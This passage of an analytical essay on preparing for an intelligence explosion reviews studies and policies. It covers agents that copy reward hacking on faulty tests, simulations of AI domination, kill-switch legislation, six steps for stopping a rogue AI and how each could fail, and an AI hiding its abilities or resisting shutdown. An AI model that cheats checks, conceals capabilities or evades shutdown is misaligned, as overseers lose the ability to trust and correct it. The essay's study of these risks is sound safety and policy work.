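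All this assumes that AIs that keep more resources multiply faster. Today companies decide which models to copy, largely based on what customers will pay for, and they can retire a model that behaves badly. Mohseni compares this to domestication rather than natural selection. People can use that power to favour AIs that care about them, but they might lose it to a superintelligence that no longer needed them.

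### Cheating that spreads between agents

Experiments with current AI suggest that bad behaviour can spread in another way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which 20,111 AI agents had to solve programming problems. One test for each problem was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

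Agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of each member's work. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated, but when it showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the result, 94% did.

Rejecting cheats was not enough to stop them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. In Mohseni's terms, the chance of detection was close to 100%, but the expected penalty was small, however good the reviewer was, because a cheating agent lost little beyond the rejected work.

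Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning that named the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. A single planted cheater was enough for cheating to start spreading, and the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

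In Mohseni's model, misaligned AIs gain an advantage by growing faster than aligned ones. In these experiments, no agent outgrew another or was retrained. The agents changed how they behaved because of what they saw others do. A police force of AIs could therefore go wrong much faster than the model implies, but it might also recover faster, as the networks did on the second problem.

Passing a faulty test is very different from taking resources from people, and every task was a programming problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so this kind of contagion is not inevitable. But Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A good record in one setting may therefore not carry over to another.

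### Who would enforce the law?

Laws and regulators could impose heavier penalties than a reviewer who only rejects bad work. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, models what he calls conditional mutualism under governance. He uses "governance" to mean everything from laws to monitoring an AI while it runs and reversing its mistakes. His simulation tracks over time how well people are doing, how developed AI is, how strong governance is and how much conflict there is. In the model, people and AI benefit each other, governance restrains conflict, and conflict damages both sides.

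| Scenario | Coexistence score | Domination score | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate governance | 0.991 | 0 | 0.060 |
| No governance | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Too much governance | 0.352 | 0 | 0.207 |

The coexistence score is high only when people, AI and governance all do well and conflict is low. Strict governance holds back AI development, so it scores badly partly because of how the score is defined. Someone who cared only about keeping people safe might reasonably prefer the third row to the second by a wide margin.

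Chakraborty also ran the simulation from 1,225 starting points, with different levels of AI development and governance. Of these runs, 52.5% ended in coexistence, 40.5% in domination by AI, and 7% in a state of little benefit to either side. He chose the starting points, so these percentages aren't the chances of each outcome in the real world. Most levels of governance led to coexistence when AI started at a low or moderate level, but AI usually came to dominate when it started out highly developed. This suggests that governance has to be in place early.

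The model offers little help with an AI that doesn't need people, because it assumes that AI continues to rely on them for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. It also leaves out strategy and hidden information, so an AI in the simulation can't pretend to obey until it is strong enough to disobey. An equation determines how strong governance is, without anyone having to make a powerful AI comply.

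People could try to enforce the rules themselves by threatening to damage an AI that broke them. Mohseni shows that for this to work on an AI that doesn't need people or care about them, the threatened loss must be a larger fraction of its output than the share of resources people need. Suppose people need a tenth of the resources and could destroy equipment that produces 20 units. The threat would be large enough against an AI that produced 100 units, which would lose a fifth of its output, but not against one that produced 1,000, which would lose a fiftieth. The threat would also give the AI a reason to disarm people.

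If AI remained a tool, its owners could use it to enforce the law, and everyone else would depend on how much those owners cared about them. If a separate AI enforced the law, people would depend on that AI's goals. Developers might try to build obedience to the law into every AI, but an AI that reliably obeyed laws protecting people would already be aligned in an important way. Mohseni concludes that binding laws don't remove the alignment problem, because somebody still has to align the enforcer.

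The economist Robin Hanson would rely on law more than on shared values. As Mohseni describes his view, people and AIs would live under laws they all accept, and people would live on income from what they own, like pensioners. Legal rights for AIs could support this arrangement while trade with people was still valuable. Once it wasn't, AIs might still respect human property if they used the same laws to settle disputes with one another and feared that robbing people would make their own property less secure. But they could also agree to make an exception for people, as European settlers did when they enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from the peoples they colonised.

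## What should be prepared if nobody knows how people will react?

The fact that nobody can predict how institutions would react to an intelligence explosion isn't enough on its own to show that we should prepare for one, though people sometimes argue that it is. Some preparations help however institutions react, but others help only if they react in a particular way.

Suppose an intelligence explosion will do damage worth 20 if institutions react strongly and 100 if they react weakly. Officials are considering two measures that cost 5 each. A general measure, such as backup systems for hospitals, would reduce the damage to 10 after a strong reaction and 60 after a weak one. A narrow measure, such as a detailed plan for an international shutdown, would prevent all the damage after a strong reaction and none after a weak one. The table shows the total loss, including the cost of the measure.

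| | Strong reaction | Weak reaction |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 20 | 100 |
| General measure | 15 | 65 |
| Narrow measure | 5 | 105 |

The general measure is better than doing nothing in both columns, so officials should buy it even if they don't know how institutions will react. The narrow measure saves 15 after a strong reaction and wastes 5 after a weak one. If *p* is the chance of a strong reaction, the narrow measure is worth buying only if 15*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*), which is true when *p* is above 25%. If officials can afford only one measure, the narrow one is the better choice only if *p* is above 80%.

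Unpredictability is therefore a reason to make only some preparations. Rough forecasts are still useful, because an official deciding whether to buy the narrow measure needs to know only whether the chance is above or below 25%.

Preparation can also change the reaction. Suppose training officials costs 5 and raises the chance of a strong reaction from 50% to 60%. The expected damage falls from 60 to 52, a reduction of 8, so the training is worthwhile even if it does nothing else. This assumes that a strong reaction is a good one. In RAND's exercises, some players reacted strongly by preparing to confront China, which might do more harm than a weak reaction.

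### What can be left to superintelligence?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an argument against preparing for anything except alignment. It holds that a misaligned superintelligence will take over, so other problems won't matter, while an aligned one will solve them better than we can. They accept this for some problems. Searching for new drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it much faster, and nanotechnology will probably arrive late enough for AI to help manage it.

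They think the argument fails for problems that arise before superintelligence can help. A small group could use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. Any superintelligence built later would probably answer to that group, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power. They expect this danger to come before an AI takeover, because an AI can seize power more easily with the help of people who already have some.

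Other problems are best dealt with early, even though they may not arise until late. Countries are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and those rules could affect how many drones they build later. A major agreement on outer space is likely by about 2027, and the last one has barely changed in nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate. Political leaders and company heads usually serve for years, so the people in charge when an intelligence explosion begins may still be in charge when it ends. They would also have to decide quickly. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had had only 24 hours to decide, they would have chosen a much riskier course.

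Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of reaching superintelligence first and China has a 20% chance, and the winner will control everything. Suppose also that each country values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, because the first gains matter most. A guaranteed 20% is worth 0.45 to China, compared with 0.2 for its chance of winning everything. A guaranteed 80% is worth 0.89 to the United States, compared with 0.8. Both should prefer to agree in advance to an 80/20 split, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. The agreement would therefore have to overcome the commitment problem, since the winner could break its promise.

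### What MacAskill and Moorhouse would do now

Most of their proposals are meant to improve decisions in general, because that would help even with problems nobody has thought of. They want people to build AI forecasters, fact-checkers and policy advisers early enough for officials to learn to trust them. When they wrote in 2025, American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best publicly available models. Companies should also decide in advance what an AI ought to do when its instructions conflict, for example if it must obey both the US president and the Constitution, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional.

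AI researchers could agree to refuse work from any company that crossed certain lines. They would have to agree soon, since the threat of refusal will have little effect once AI can do their jobs.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing on a trigger point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half the work of AI researchers. Without one, each advance may look too small to justify a response. The trigger would need a careful definition. According to Anthropic's figures, by August 2026 Claude had a part in most of the company's AI research but did none of it alone, so the company was either well past the trigger or far from it, depending on the definition.

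They compare preparation to home insurance, which is no use to someone who waits until they see smoke to buy it. Much of this preparation costs little if an intelligence explosion never happens. For example, a company that promises to add safeguards if a test reveals a dangerous ability pays only for the test until then. This is a strong argument for cheap, reversible measures. It is a weaker argument for new emergency powers, which officials could misuse even without an intelligence explosion.

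### Plans for a loss of control

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed preparing for AI emergencies by borrowing from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts already prepare for threats without knowing what form they will take or when they will come. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found that there was still no agreement on which warning signs mattered and no clear threshold for an emergency response. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) noted that a Californian law, a US Senate bill and an EU code of practice all mentioned loss of control, but policymakers had no shared understanding of what it meant.

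One proposed threshold is whether people could still reverse the situation. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, describes its five-level scale in *Q&A* (2026). At level 3, several warning signs have appeared together, but people can still correct the problem. At level 4, people may be losing that ability because the AI is hiding what it does or working against its safeguards.

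In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends different responses depending on whether the AI is working against people. AI systems might get out of control by accident, for instance by competing for electricity faster than anyone can intervene. Breaking the connection between them would end the incident, so he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. An AI that resists control would adapt to whatever people did, and for this case he recommends planned escalation. Officials would start with closer monitoring and isolate particular machines, then shut down networks and data centres. As a last resort, they would cut power to whole regions and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

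Officials would have to remove the threat, not just contain the AI, before they restored power and networks, because the AI could leave dormant copies on ordinary devices or persuade somebody to release it. Gruetzemacher does not cover detecting an incident or confirming what is happening, which are among the weakest parts of current preparations.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the bill Lieu and Moran introduced in July, would give part of such a plan legal force. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. They would need to be able to shut the system down and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow, suspend or shut down the system. The company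 could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or face fines of up to $20 million a day.

The bill counts an AI's interference with a shutdown as an incident, along with unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. But it excludes structured testing. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a test, so lawyers could argue about whether it would have counted. A company that had built a dangerous model but not yet sold much access to it would be exempt, unless the department used its power to change the definition.

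### Could anyone pull the plug?

A shutdown order is useful only if somebody can carry it out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps for stopping an AI, the last of which is the bluntest.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the AI | Its developer or the company using it | The AI hides what it is doing |
| 2. Revoke its passwords and network access | The developer or cloud provider | It has accounts nobody knows about |
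| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | The centre's operator | The operator refuses, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Many private firms | They miss one connection |
| 6. Cut its electricity | A utility or the government | Backup power keeps it running, or it moves abroad |

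According to one analysis, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an AI's power fast enough. In two recent events, data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power. Officials would also have to find the building where the AI was running. Running a model takes much less computing than training it, so they would have many more places to search. Current proposals mostly concern who should decide to stop an AI, rather than how to do it.

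Six steps offer less protection if a single deception could defeat them all. If each step had a 50% chance of failing and the failures were independent, all six would fail less than 2% of the time. But an AI with the goal of staying in operation would try to make them fail together, for example by falsifying its operators' records so that nobody realised there was anything to stop.

Some governments have prepared more than others. China's national emergency plan has listed AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks since February 2025, and national guidelines define severity levels and a four-phase response, according to The Strategist, an Australian policy site. Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. California, New York and the EU require companies to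 report AI incidents, but The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, says no US federal plan covers what happens after a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

After the summer's incidents, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. Kingdon would have expected this, since the proposal existed before the incidents. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) explains that the order asks experts to consider a kill switch but doesn't require one.

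### Tools for slowing development

Stopping a rogue AI is different from slowing the research that might produce one. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July wanted tools that would make a slowdown possible, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three ways to achieve it.

The leading country could build a lead and then use it to slow down. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead of their Chinese rivals and halve their pace. The rivals close the gap by half a month every month and catch up after 24 months, during which the Americans make 12 months' worth of progress. The Americans therefore get an extra year for safety work, equal to the length of their lead. They would get the same extra year by stopping completely until their rivals caught up. But building a lead means racing first, and the rivals might speed up or steal the technology.

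Governments could also adopt rules that make sense anyway and would slow development as a side effect, such as compulsory safety tests before release. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such rules would probably need international agreement, because otherwise countries that ignored them would gain an advantage.

They also suggest starting the intelligence explosion sooner. Suppose software can become at most 1,000 times more efficient. If human researchers achieve a 100-fold gain before AI takes over the work, AI can add only another tenfold before it needs more chips. The fastest period would then be shorter and easier to manage, but everyone would have less time to prepare. Much of the opportunity may also have passed, since METR's best guess is that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic.

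Any agreement to slow down AI development would need a way to check compliance. The Future Society says no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are, what is running on them or whether companies are keeping their safety commitments. A government in that position could order a slowdown at home without knowing whether it had happened, and checking a rival country would be even harder.

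The kill switch bill would not fill this gap. Its powers would apply to existing AI systems, not to the training of new ones, and officials could use them only after an incident. But as AI does more of a company's research, an order to slow down the models doing it would increasingly slow the company's progress.

### Resilience in society

Officials may hesitate to shut down an AI if the shutdown itself would hurt people. Resilience reduces that harm, which lets officials act earlier and on weaker evidence. Suppose cutting off a region's networks would do 50 units of damage, and a rogue AI would do 200 if nobody stopped it. Officials should order the shutdown only if they think the danger is at least 25% likely to be real. If hospitals and food suppliers could manage without the network, so that the shutdown did only 10 units of damage, a 5% chance would be enough.

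Gruetzemacher gives priority to food, medicine and backup power for this reason. He also wants engineers to remove some of the ways an AI could become unstoppable. For example, they could give people a physical way to shut down power plants quickly, or build robots that won't act without authorisation from a protected chip. People wouldn't need to outwit a superintelligence if its plan required something physically or mathematically impossible. Such protection is more plausible for particular machines than for a whole society, because an AI could still persuade the people who control these safeguards.

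In *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), retired US Army officer George Franco describes what civil defence might involve. American emergency services can bring in help from other regions after a hurricane, but an AI-assisted attack could hit every region at once. Franco recommends local stocks of food, fuel and medicine, training for volunteers, and practice in running essential services by hand. He writes that a failure to plan for manual operation may have worsened the disruption to fuel supplies on the American East Coast after hackers attacked the Colonial Pipeline in 2021. Sweden and Taiwan already have comprehensive civil defence programmes, but he considers American preparations overdue.

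Resilience is the closest real equivalent to the general measure in the decision example. A hospital that can work without the internet is better prepared for AI, and also for a storm, a war or an ordinary criminal attack. But resilience would not protect people from a superintelligence that was free to act for years, because stockpiles run out.

### Commitments made while people have leverage

Leverage over an AI comes from its need for what people supply, or from the costs they can impose on it. Mohseni makes six recommendations for the period before people lose both:

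1. Track how much AI depends on people, as well as how capable it is.
2. Preserve people's ability to impose costs on an AI if bargaining fails.
3. Build ways to hold AI to future terms while people can still halt the transition to more independent AI.
4. Don't make the decision to halt depend only on capability.
5. Make the expected penalty for misaligned AIs at least as large as the share of resources that aligned ones leave to people, and choose monitors from outside the AIs they watch.
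6. Treat control of computing as a question of who benefits, as well as a question of safety.

In his model, the two sources of leverage are added together. Suppose people need 10% of all resources to be as well off as before AI. An AI that would lose only 4% of its output without their help has no reason to give them that much. If they could also destroy 8% of its output, their combined leverage would be 12%, enough to make an acceptable deal possible. A government that tracked only test scores might not notice either source of leverage shrinking.

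The recommendation to preserve people's ability to penalize an AI carries a risk. The threat of shutdown can give an AI a reason to attack first, so an unreliable kill switch could be more dangerous than having none.

Mohseni wants commitments made early because people and the AI would be bargaining over the terms, and later terms would reflect the AI's greater power. Without early commitments, the commitment problem gives people a reason to halt the transition. Partial alignment doesn't necessarily help. In one of his examples, a moderately caring AI makes a halt more likely because people already have a good arrangement they don't want to risk.

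Any mechanism would have to bind an AI that might later outthink whoever enforced it, and nobody has shown how to do that. Existing commitments are mostly promises by companies and governments. RAND researchers found that companies' safety frameworks differed even on how to escalate a risk.

The fourth recommendation follows from an AI's reason to hide its abilities. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 100 to a highly capable AI, hiding its abilities reduces its payoff by 20 whether or not it is caught, and people would halt it if they knew how capable it was. It gains by hiding unless tests would catch it at least 80% of the time. An aligned AI that wanted to continue would have the same reason to hide, so concealment would not prove that it was misaligned. MacAskill and Moorhouse's trigger point would give an AI this reason to hide if crossing it automatically led to a halt.

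### How preparation could do harm

Emergency powers could entrench the people who hold them. Mohseni warns that control of chips and data centres gives leverage only to the people who exercise it, and everyone else then depends on how those people treat them. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a similar danger in combining all advanced AI development into one project, which might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but would also concentrate power. They would rather spread data centres and chip production across several democracies.

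The kill switch bill has some protections against abuse. The department would have to report each order to Congress, and a company could challenge it in federal court. But orders would have no expiry date, and a company's request for reconsideration would be automatically denied if the department didn't answer within five days. Not passing a new law wouldn't prevent abuse either, because officials can stretch existing rules, as they did in June 2026. A law written in advance can set clearer limits, and legislators have more reason to insist on them while they don't know which party will be in office.

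A plan might also be designed for the wrong kind of emergency. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that a company can stop a malicious customer by closing an account, but stopping an escaped agent may require several broader and more disruptive measures at once. The bill's 15-day reporting limit would suit a slow investigation better than an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which was over in four days.

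Planners can reduce this risk by preparing what many different emergencies would require. An up-to-date list of who controls each data centre, and how to reach them at night, would help against a criminal, a foreign army or an escaped AI. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommends building the government's ability to notice new risks, adapt its policies and respond to incidents, none of which depends on one scenario. Somebody must also have the authority to use these abilities. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out that it is unclear who would declare that an AI incident had become an international emergency.

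The most serious objection may be that a kill switch gives false comfort. President Trump said of AI systems that we "always have something to stop them" (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). Colgan and colleagues' findings suggest otherwise, at least for electricity. Suppose a company without a kill switch would accept a 2% chance of losing control of a model. It then installs a switch that it believes will work nine times in ten, and releases a model with a 10% chance of getting out of control. If the company is right about the switch, the chance of a lasting loss of control is 1%. If the switch works only half the time, the chance is 5%, and everyone would have been safer without it.

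The remedy is to test the switch under realistic conditions. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI companies hold regular exercises. The kill switch bill provides for checks after a shutdown order, but doesn't explicitly require a company to practise beforehand.

### Preparing or preventing?

MIRI would rather stop anyone from building superintelligence, and thinks an aggressive enough policy response could avert the extinction it expects. If it is right, emergency food and backup generators would not help once a superintelligence existed. They would still help with accidents caused by weaker AI, but time spent planning for life after an intelligence explosion might be better spent preventing one.

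Gruetzemacher replies that resilience is politically easier than a slowdown and can begin immediately. The American and Chinese governments' reactions to Amodei's proposal in September support him. But prevention has public support. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused.

Preparation and prevention overlap more than the dispute suggests. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a proposal based on China's emergency system, compares the choice to fire safety and deals mainly with the equivalent of fire-resistant building codes, which stop fires from starting, rather than fire escapes. Governments would need to know where advanced chips were and what was running on them whether they wanted to enforce a ban, slow development or find an escaped AI.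 Franco recommends civil defence and also suggests that superintelligence may be a road "better left untraveled".

A ban resembles the narrow measure in the decision example because it works only if enough governments enforce it, but it can still be a good investment. When a campaign costs 5 and a successful ban would prevent damage of 1,000, the campaign is worth funding if it raises the chance of success by more than half a percentage point. Someone who accepts MIRI's view of the danger should therefore support prevention even if it will probably fail. They can also support preparations such as generators for hospitals.

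Some proposals conflict. Starting the intelligence explosion earlier, to make its fastest period easier to manage, would use up time that a campaign for a ban needs. Building a national lead could have the same effect if it provoked other countries to race. The choice between these proposals and a ban depends on whether people think superintelligence is coming anyway, which partly depends on how many people act as if it is.
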